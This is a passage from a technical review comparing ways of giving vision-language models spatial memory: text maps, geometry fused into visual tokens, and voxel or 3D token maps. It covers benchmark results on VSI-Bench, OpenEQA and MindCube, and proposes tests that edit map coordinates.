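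The main comparison never gives the model the coordinates without the rotation, so it is unclear how much each contributes. The best allocentric average was only 50.8%, compared with 34.0% for guessing. Since the rotation is exact, many of the remaining errors probably come from wrong estimates of where objects are and which way they face.

### A written memory that made answers worse

SpatialMem suggests that a metric map does not always help. It builds its memory once from ordinary video, before it is given any questions. Walls, doors and windows form the top layer, with objects attached to them, and a typical scene takes up 14 KB.

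On VSI-Bench it scored 37.5, slightly above the 35.7 of a 7-billion-parameter video model. It did much better on room size (41.4 vs. 24.4) but much worse on counting (24.9 vs. 48.6). Only 56.3% of the objects and places named in the questions matched anything in the memory, which makes counting from it unreliable.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the memory on 953 questions from OpenEQA, a benchmark of open-ended questions about places seen earlier. GPT-4o answered under several conditions:

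| What GPT-4o received | Score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 44.5 |
| The memory, written as text | 35.1 |
| Eight evenly spaced frames | 61.6 |
| Eight frames chosen with the memory | 62.0 |
| Fifty evenly spaced frames | 70.9 |

The model scored lower with the written memory than without it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the text limited the model to a short inventory and discouraged sensible guesses. Many OpenEQA questions are about appearance, which coordinates don't capture, but the text also lowered the score on locating objects, from 34.8 to 21.3. Adding the text to the chosen frames lowered the score by 4.9 points, so the lack of pictures was not the only problem.

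The map was more useful for choosing frames than for replacing them. Using it to retrieve frames brought accuracy back to the level of ordinary frames, but not above it. Eight evenly spaced frames already covered these single rooms well. With only two frames, retrieval scored 52.7 and even spacing scored 50.0.

### The case for a map that people can inspect

Besides improving accuracy, a written map can help a person find the cause of an error. Suppose a model wrongly answers that the chair in the example room is "back-left". The answer alone doesn't show what went wrong. If the model has also written out its coordinates and calculation, a person can compare the coordinates with the room and repeat the rotation by hand. A misplaced lamp would point to a fault in perception, while correct positions followed by a wrong sign would point to a fault in reasoning. The person could then correct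 the faulty entry and run the question again.

*Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (2025) describes software that keeps every version of a map, so a user can trace a contradiction to the update that caused it and undo that update, which isn't possible with a key-value cache.

The argument holds only if the answer comes from the map through the written steps. An example from *Map2Thought* shows how easily an answer can depart from those steps. Asked for the distance between a backpack and a table, the model subtracts half the size of each object's box from the distance between their centres and gets 0.49 m. It then answers 0.7 m, because its instructions let it adjust the result using the video. Adjusting upward is sensible, since each box encloses its object and the true gap can't be smaller than the gap between the boxes. But the step from 0.49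 to 0.7 happens inside the network, so nobody can check it.

### Errors before the map, and details outside it

A wrong coordinate looks as precise as a right one. Map2Thought scored about 15 points lower with its own maps than with true ones. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (2026) reports a wider gap on 102 questions about which objects had appeared or disappeared. Perfect scene graphs, which record objects and their relations, gave a score of 100, while graphs built from images gave 68.6.

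*Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (2025) added random noise to a system's depth estimates, object positions and facing directions. The system tolerated moderate noise and was most sensitive to errors in position. Facing direction may still be harder to estimate correctly. In *Geo3R* (2026), which supplies a model with geometric measurements, the orientation tool was correct 71.5% of the time and the depth tool 89.2%.

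With an explicit map, a developer who has the correct layout can at least see such errors. But a user who asks a robot where the keys are usually has nothing to compare the map with, and may trust it more because its coordinates have decimals.

Even a perfectly accurate list of boxes omits details such as whether a door is open or what colour a cushion is. Developers can add these details to the entries, but this makes the list longer and creates more places for errors. Linking each entry to the frames that show the object, as SpatialMem does, seems better, because the model can use the map to find the relevant frames and get the missing details from them.

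### Answers that ignore the map

A model may not use a map even when the map is correct, as the MindCube model with 89% correct maps and no better answers suggests. *ViSRA* (2026) gives an example of a different failure, in which a model answered correctly from a video but wrongly when it also received the true map. Written reasoning can also contain errors even when the answer is right. In an example from *SpatialChain* (2026), InternVL3.5-8B reached the right answer but invented details of the scene, such as a nearby "body of water".

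Testing a model by adding noise to its map can give ambiguous results. *Geo3R* reports that noise of up to 50% in the supplied measurements hardly affected accuracy, and concludes that the model relies on their order rather than their exact values. But a model that didn't use the measurements would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the measurements in a way that should reverse the answer.

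### Editing one coordinate

In the example room, changing a single number for the lamp is enough:

| Lamp's position in the map | Where the chair should be, seen from the table facing the lamp |
|---|---|
| (0, 4), unchanged | Front-left |
| (0, 5) | Front-left |
| (0, −4) | Front-right |
| (6, 4) | Back-left |

The edit to (0, 5) is a control. A model that uses the map should keep its answer after this edit and change it in the last two cases. If its answer changes after every edit, the edits may just be disrupting its output.

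Several studies have run parts of this test. *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (2026) comes closest to running all of it. It gives Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite an accurate list of objects, then removes, duplicates, shifts or resizes one object that the question names. Comparison conditions add unrelated objects, delete half of the other objects, or replace the list with one from another room. The answer should move in a known direction when the study doubles an object's box in a size question, or adds or removes an object in a counting question. There is no such general rule for shifting an object, so a test of positions has to calculate the expected answer to each question, as in the table above.

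*Spatial Harness* damaged true MindCube maps in a similar way. Turning one object by 90 degrees lowered accuracy from 98.25% to 96.06%, and turning two lowered it to 94.32%, so the map evidently affects some answers. These small drops don't measure how closely the system follows the map, because many questions may not depend on the direction the altered object faces. A better measure would be the share of answers that changed to match the edit, among only the questions whose answers the edit should change.

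*Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?* (2026) edits the 3D scene instead of a text list. When the researchers moved a lamp from above a table to below it, the model correctly reversed its answer. It also responded correctly when they removed some keyboards or one of two chairs, but these are three selected examples.

All three studies edit a map or scene that the model did not produce itself, and Dan's experiment already showed that leading models can follow a map in the prompt. It is harder to show that a model relies on a map it has just written while the images are still in context.

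*Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026) describes a suitable technique, applied to text-only models that draw pictures by writing code. The researchers stopped a model after its first drawing statement, added the statement it would have written next, either unchanged or with new coordinates, and let the model continue. They changed only the coordinate digits, so the wording, colours and sizes stayed the same. They scored 26,316 continuations on what the model drew next, and did not test answers to questions about a room.

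The same procedure would work for a video, though none of these studies reports trying it. After the model wrote its map, the software would change the lamp's second coordinate from 4 to −4, and the model would continue from the edited map to its answer. The experiment would need to run once with the frames in context and once with them deleted. If the answer matched the edited map only when the frames were deleted, the model would be using the map as a substitute for the frames, and the map would explain little about how the model answers when the frames are in context.

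## Giving the model a map as tokens

A written map entry for a sofa contains a name and a few numbers, and leaves out nearly everything else the camera recorded. Developers can instead pass geometry to the model as vectors in the same format as its visual tokens. These vectors can carry appearance, shape and position together, but the model must be trained to use them, and a person can't read them.

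These designs differ in how much of a map they build. Spatial-MLLM and VLM-3R only add geometry to each visual token. SpaceMind++ builds a map of the room and copies information from it back to the visual tokens, while Cog3DMap gives the language model the map's tokens instead of the image tokens. All four need a geometry encoder every time they process a video, whereas Wang and Gao's method, which uses a penalty to shape hidden states during training, does not.

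### Adding geometry to visual tokens

A geometry encoder learns from images with known 3D structure to estimate depth, camera pose and 3D points from ordinary pictures. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-MLLM*, attached VGGT, the encoder that JanusVLN also uses, to Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Their system works in four steps:

1. Sixteen frames go to both VGGT and Qwen's own vision encoder, which describes what each patch shows.
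2. VGGT's layers alternate between attention within one frame and attention across all frames. Its features for a patch of the lamp can therefore draw on other views of the lamp.
3. The software rearranges VGGT's features so that they line up with Qwen's, patch by patch.
4. A small network merges the matching features into one visual token, so the language model receives no more tokens than it would without VGGT.

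VGGT also produces features for the camera's pose. Wu and colleagues left these out of the merged tokens and used them to choose the frames instead. VGGT first processes 128 frames, and a program works out which small cubes of the scene each frame shows. The program then picks 16 frames that together cover as many cubes as possible. The cubes amount to a rough 3D map of the room, but the language model doesn't receive this map.

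Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-3R*, used a different encoder, CUT3R, which takes the frames in order and updates an internal state after each one. It estimates points in metres, whereas VGGT's scale is only relative. For every frame, CUT3R supplies 729 vectors for the scene's geometry and one for the camera's view. Each visual token $h_i$ attends to these 730 vectors and adds the result to itself:

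$$h_i'=h_i+\sum_{j=1}^{730}a_{ij}v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ and values $v_j$ work as in the attention formula at the start, except that the values now come from CUT3R.

In both models the layout stays implicit, because every merged token still belongs to a patch of a frame. A lamp visible in twelve frames has twelve sets of tokens, which are not grouped under one position, so the language model has to infer that they show the same lamp.

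Human-readable coordinates are not necessarily easier for a network to use. When Fan and colleagues fused CUT3R's 3D points, the VSI-Bench score was 57.9, compared with 60.9 when they fused its internal features and 57.7 with no geometry. They suggest that point clouds are too sparse and uneven to encode well.

### How much of the gain comes from geometry

Models with geometry encoders usually also train on large sets of spatial questions, and that training alone could raise their scores. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, tested this with a model that adds VGGT's features to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Their own system, GeoSR, also hides 80% of the visual tokens in half of the training steps, so that the model has to use the geometry, and adds a learned gate that sets how much geometry enters each token.

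| VSI-Bench score | Before spatial training | Trained without geometry | With geometry added | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-MLLM | 30.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 48.4 |
| VLM-3R | 35.6 | 57.7 | 60.9 | 60.9 |
| GeoSR | 33.0 | 49.8 | 50.2 | 51.9 |

Training accounts for most of the improvement in all three. Spatial-MLLM gained 17.8 points, of which 14.3 came from fine-tuning the ordinary model and only 1.2 from adding VGGT. Reinforcement learning added 1.0 and the choice of frames 1.3. For videos in which objects also move, Zhang and colleagues used another encoder and found that simple fusion lowered the score from 64.0 to 62.8, while GeoSR raised it to 66.1.

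VLM-3R gives the best evidence that geometry helps. The full model averaged 60.9, while a version with the same kind of extra attention layer but no geometry averaged 58.1, so the layer itself explains little of the gain. Leaving out the geometry vectors lowered the average to 59.5, and leaving out the camera vector lowered it to 59.1 (one sentence in the paper gives 50.09, probably a misprint). Some tasks improved much more than the average, with relative direction rising from 68.9 to 80.5 and absolute distance from 43.6 to 49.4, but counting did not improve.

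The direction score should be read with some caution, because 86,441 of the 207,779 training questions were about relative direction, according to the supplement to the conference version, *VLM-3R* (2026). On OpenEQA, which the model had not trained on, it scored 51.6 on spatial questions, compared with 50.0 for the original model, but 1.7 points lower than the original on the other questions.

In the supplement's comparison of the two encoders, replacing CUT3R with VGGT lowered the room-size score from 67.1 to 54.0, below the 63.7 that the model reached without geometry. VGGT doesn't supply metres, which could explain part of the drop but can't explain all of it, because absolute distance needs metres just as much and its score was 49.8 with VGGT and 49.4 with CUT3R.

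These comparisons retrain the model without geometry, so it may learn another way to answer. Testing whether a trained model uses its geometry requires changing the geometry after training. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *GeoReader*, on a system that represents each view with one token for camera pose and one for depth. They first kept the language model fixed and trained small networks, called readers, to produce tokens it could use to describe the geometry in words, such as how far the camera had moved and turned between two pictures. They then fixed the readers and trained the language model to answer spatial questions.

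With exact camera geometry, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on MindCube's test questions. Removing the content of the geometric tokens lowered this to 77.2%, and swapping camera poses between views lowered it to 63.1%. False poses lowered the score more than missing ones, which is good evidence that the model was following them. The evidence would be stronger if the wrong answers matched the false poses, but we can't tell that from these scores.

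Li and colleagues also tested 3DThinker, a model trained to generate internal vectors that resemble VGGT's features. Setting those vectors to zero left the model's accuracy essentially unchanged. Training a model to reproduce geometry therefore doesn't guarantee that its answers depend on that geometry.

### SpaceMind++: a map behind the visual tokens

*SpaceMind++* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects repeated sightings of the same place before passing them to the language model. The system uses InternVL3-8B and VGGT and, like the models above, starts with appearance features, geometric features and an estimated 3D point for every patch. It then sets the map's origin to the average of the points to which VGGT assigns high confidence. The map's coordinate frame stays fixed to the scene however the camera moves.

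Next, the system divides the space into voxels, up to 100 along each side. A patch at position $P$ goes into the voxel with index

$$u=\left\lfloor\frac{P-c}{r}\right\rfloor+50$$

along each axis, where $c$ is the origin and $r$ the width of a voxel. Suppose $r$ is 0.02 and one view places part of the lamp at 0.425 from the origin along one axis. Its index is 21 + 50 = 71. If another view places the same part at 0.435, the index is again 71, and the two sightings share a voxel. At 0.445 the index would be 72, and the lamp would start to spread over two voxels.

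Within each voxel, the system discards features that differ too much from the average and averages the rest. It also stores the mean position and the time the place first came into view. If more than 5,000 voxels are occupied, it keeps a random 5,000.

Gu and colleagues call the map metric, but $r$ is on VGGT's relative scale, so the result is at best a similarity map.

The voxels then exchange information through attention that takes their positions into account. A small network converts each position into a vector and adds it to the voxel's features. The system also rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to the coordinates. For one coordinate $x$ and one pair of numbers in each vector,

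$$(R_{\omega x_i}q)\cdot(R_{\omega x_j}k)=q\cdot R_{\omega(x_j-x_i)}k$$

where $R_\theta$ is a rotation by the angle $\theta$ and $\omega$ is a fixed rate. The match between two voxels then depends on the displacement from one to the other. A chair and a table can affect each other in the same way wherever the pair stands in the room.

Finally, each visual token attends to the voxels and adds the result to its own features. A gate computed from the token's appearance controls how much it adds. After several rounds of both kinds of attention, the language model receives the updated visual tokens but not the voxels. The number of visual tokens hasn't changed, so the map doesn't reduce the language model's computation, and processing up to 5,000 voxels adds more.

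SpaceMind++ scored 73.2 on VSI-Bench, three points more than SpaceMind, an earlier model that fuses geometry without a voxel map. The ablations don't separate the map from other changes very well:

| Version | Training questions | VSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, no geometry | 626,000 | 63.7 |
| InternVL3-8B with VGGT | 626,000 | 64.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, fusion layers but no map | 626,000 | 66.3 |
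| InternVL3.5-8B, fusion layers and map | 626,000 | 68.9 |
| InternVL3-8B, map and 3D position codes | 900,000 | 73.2 |

The best estimate of the map's own contribution is the 2.6-point difference between the two InternVL3.5 versions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the last step, which adds the position codes, also changes the base model and adds about 270,000 questions. Therefore, no result isolates the effect of the coordinates.

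The extra questions come from the Cambrian-S training data, which had greatly improved that model's score for order of appearance. SpaceMind++ also improved most on SpaceMind in this task, from 70.7 to 84.1, and the task accounts for more than half of its lead.

Results on other benchmarks are mixed. On SPBench, SpaceMind++ beat SpaceMind by 5.1 points on questions with several views and by 1.4 points on questions with one, as expected of a map that combines views. But on SPAR-Bench's questions about distances between objects, SpaceMind++ scored 39.8 with one view and 33.0 with several. SpaceR-7B, which has no voxel map, scored 62.4 with one view and 61.6 with several.

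### Cog3DMap: map tokens in place of image tokens

*Cog3DMap* (Gwak, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds a 3D memory one view at a time and gives the language model the contents of that memory instead of a token for every patch of every frame.

For each new frame, a reconstruction network called Point3R estimates the 3D position of every pixel, using the geometric features already in memory. Qwen3-VL's vision encoder supplies appearance features. The system combines these into one candidate token per patch, with a position $p$, appearance features $f$ and geometric features $g$, and compares the candidates with the memory:

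- If a stored token lies within a distance $\delta$ of any candidate, the average of the candidates within that distance replaces it.
- If a stored token has no candidate that close, it stays as it is.
- If a candidate has no stored token that close, it becomes a new entry.

In an example with $\delta$ = 0.2 m, the memory has one token for the chair at (0, 0) and one for the lamp at (0, 4). A new frame produces candidates for the lamp at (0.1, 4) and the table at (3, 0). The lamp's token moves to (0.1, 4), the chair's stays where it is, and the table gets a new token. The memory now holds three tokens for the four patches processed so far.

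The new average does not include the old lamp token, so a blurred last view can replace a sharp earlier one. The rules also cannot record that a place has become empty. If someone moves the lamp and the camera later looks at its old corner, the new points fall on the wall behind. Lamp tokens more than $\delta$ from the wall and floor would stay, and the map would show a lamp in both places. Gwak and colleagues mention a related problem, that an object passing through a place overwrites what the memory held there.

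When the map is complete, each entry $k$ becomes one token for the language model:

$$v_k=f_k+\mathrm{Prj}(g_k)$$

$\mathrm{Prj}$ is a small trained network. The formula does not include the position $p_k$. The software uses positions to decide which tokens to merge, then passes the tokens on in time order with ordinary sequence numbers. The language model can therefore learn where an entry is located only from that entry's features.

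Gwak and colleagues tested this choice on Scan2Cap, where a model receives an object's coordinates and has to describe the object. The score measures how closely the wording matches people's descriptions. Appearance features alone scored 65.2. The best of three ways of adding coordinates raised this to 71.7, and geometric features without coordinates raised it to 79.4. Adding coordinates to the geometric features lowered the score to between 76.6 and 78.0. Gwak and colleagues infer that the geometric features already contain enough information about position.

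The same benchmark is their main evidence for merging tokens. A version that added geometry to ordinary visual tokens scored 59.5, about 20 points below the map. That version may have been unusually weak, since it also did worse than appearance features alone. Their table of published results lists 80.0 for VG-LLM, another model that adds geometry to ordinary visual tokens.

On VSI-Bench, Cog3DMap scored 65.1 and VLM-3R 60.9. Most of the difference comes from order of appearance, where Cog3DMap scored 67.9 and VLM-3R 40.1. Their averages on the other seven tasks differ by less than a point. VLM-3R's training had no questions about order, so Gwak and colleagues added a set of 73,000 questions to cover it. They also started from a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which Gu and colleagues list at 66.3 on order of appearance without this training. The map therefore probably contributed little to Cog3DMap's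 score on that task. It may have helped with absolute distance and relative direction, where Cog3DMap led by about 5 points each, but the paper doesn't give a VSI-Bench score for the same model trained without a map.

The savings in tokens are easier to credit to the map. On RoboFAC, a set of questions about robot videos, Gwak and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with the same settings with and without it:

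| Videos | Fewer visual tokens with the map | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 26.8% | +2.7 points |
| Medium | 68.9% | +2.1 points |
| Long | 90.2% | Nearly the same |

Each frame takes 192 tokens in this test, so fifty frames take 9,600, and a 90.2% reduction would leave about 940. The reduction applies only to the language model, because Point3R and the vision encoder still process every frame.

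Extra frames did not make the map more useful. The Scan2Cap score peaked at 79.4 with 32 frames, the number used in training, and fell to 69.2 with 512. A map that merges repeated sightings well should not lose 10 points when given more of them, although Gwak and colleagues describe this performance as robust. Errors in the estimated positions may build up, or later views may overwrite better earlier ones.

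### What a person can inspect

A person can plot the positions in either map and see, for example, that the reconstruction has bent a straight wall. As with the voxel grids described earlier, finding out what stands at a certain spot takes a probe or some other trained decoder. The earlier tests for explicit memory give different answers for the parts of each design:

| | Spatial-MLLM and VLM-3R | SpaceMind++ | Cog3DMap | Map in words |
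|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place index | No | In the voxel map | In the 3D memory | Depends on the format |
| Units | None a person can read | Relative scale only | Depends on the reconstruction | If the writer adds them |
| Readable without a decoder | No | Positions and times of first sighting | Positions | Yes |
| One entry editable alone | No | Not in what the language model receives | Deletion is possible, moving is hard | Yes |
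| Outlasts the images | No | Not as built, since the visual tokens remain the input | Yes | Yes |

Cog3DMap comes closest to explicit memory, but its positions are explicit only to the software that manages the map. The language model receives neither the coordinates nor a searchable index, so it has the positions only implicitly. SpaceMind++ uses coordinates more directly, but only in the layers before the language model. As with JanusVLN's point clouds, plotting either map helps check the reconstruction but doesn't show how the language model represents the layout.

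Gwak and colleagues also plotted which map tokens receive the most attention when the model answers a question about an object. These tokens cluster around the object, although the training never directly rewarded this. Such a plot can help a person notice, for example, that the model attended to the wrong cabinet. An experimenter would have to delete those tokens and ask again to find out whether the answer depends on them.

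### Token maps compared with maps in words

The token maps have the higher scores on VSI-Bench, but the systems differ in base model and training data:

| | Average | Absolute distance | Relative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map2Thought (map in words) | 61.0 | 55.0 | About 70 |
| VLM-3R (geometry added, no map) | 60.9 | 49.4 | 80.5 |
| Cog3DMap | 65.1 | 54.8 | 85.6 |
| SpaceMind++ | 73.2 | 62.4 | 89.7 |

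Map2Thought matches Cog3DMap on distance, where it can subtract one coordinate from another. Token maps have an advantage on questions about details that an explicit map leaves out, because their entries keep the appearance of each place. *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that absolute distance and room size improved substantially when a model received only an explicit code for the scene's geometry, but counting fell to 41.4, from between 58.1 and 70.3 with frames. Frames and code together worked best for three of the four models, with gains of 2.1 to 9.2 points.

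A text map usually uses fewer tokens than a token map. If an entry with a name, a position and a box takes about 40 tokens, fifty objects need 2,000, while Cog3DMap allowed up to 8,000 map tokens per scene in training. Token maps also require access to the model's inputs and a training run, which took about 40 GPU-hours for Cog3DMap on VSI-Bench and about 2,600 for SpaceMind++. For long videos and questions about appearance, though, a token map of a few thousand tokens may use fewer tokens than the video frames that would have to accompany a text map.

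Reconstruction errors lower accuracy with geometric tokens, as they did with Map2Thought's written maps. Li and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on MindCube with exact camera geometry and 81.1% with estimated geometry, although its training may also have differed between the two conditions. A model trained with a token map can learn to allow for typical errors, and SpaceMind++ keeps the original visual tokens, so its language model can still use the images if the map is wrong. But neither Gu and colleagues nor Gwak and colleagues added errors to a map to measure how much error their models tolerate.

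Maps in words are much easier to correct. In Cog3DMap, changing $p_k$ after the map is complete would not affect the answer, because the language model never receives $p_k$. An experimenter could instead render the same artificial room twice, with the lamp in a different place each time, and swap only the lamp's tokens between the two maps. If the model uses the map, its answers about the lamp should change to match the other room, while those about the chair and the table should stay the same.
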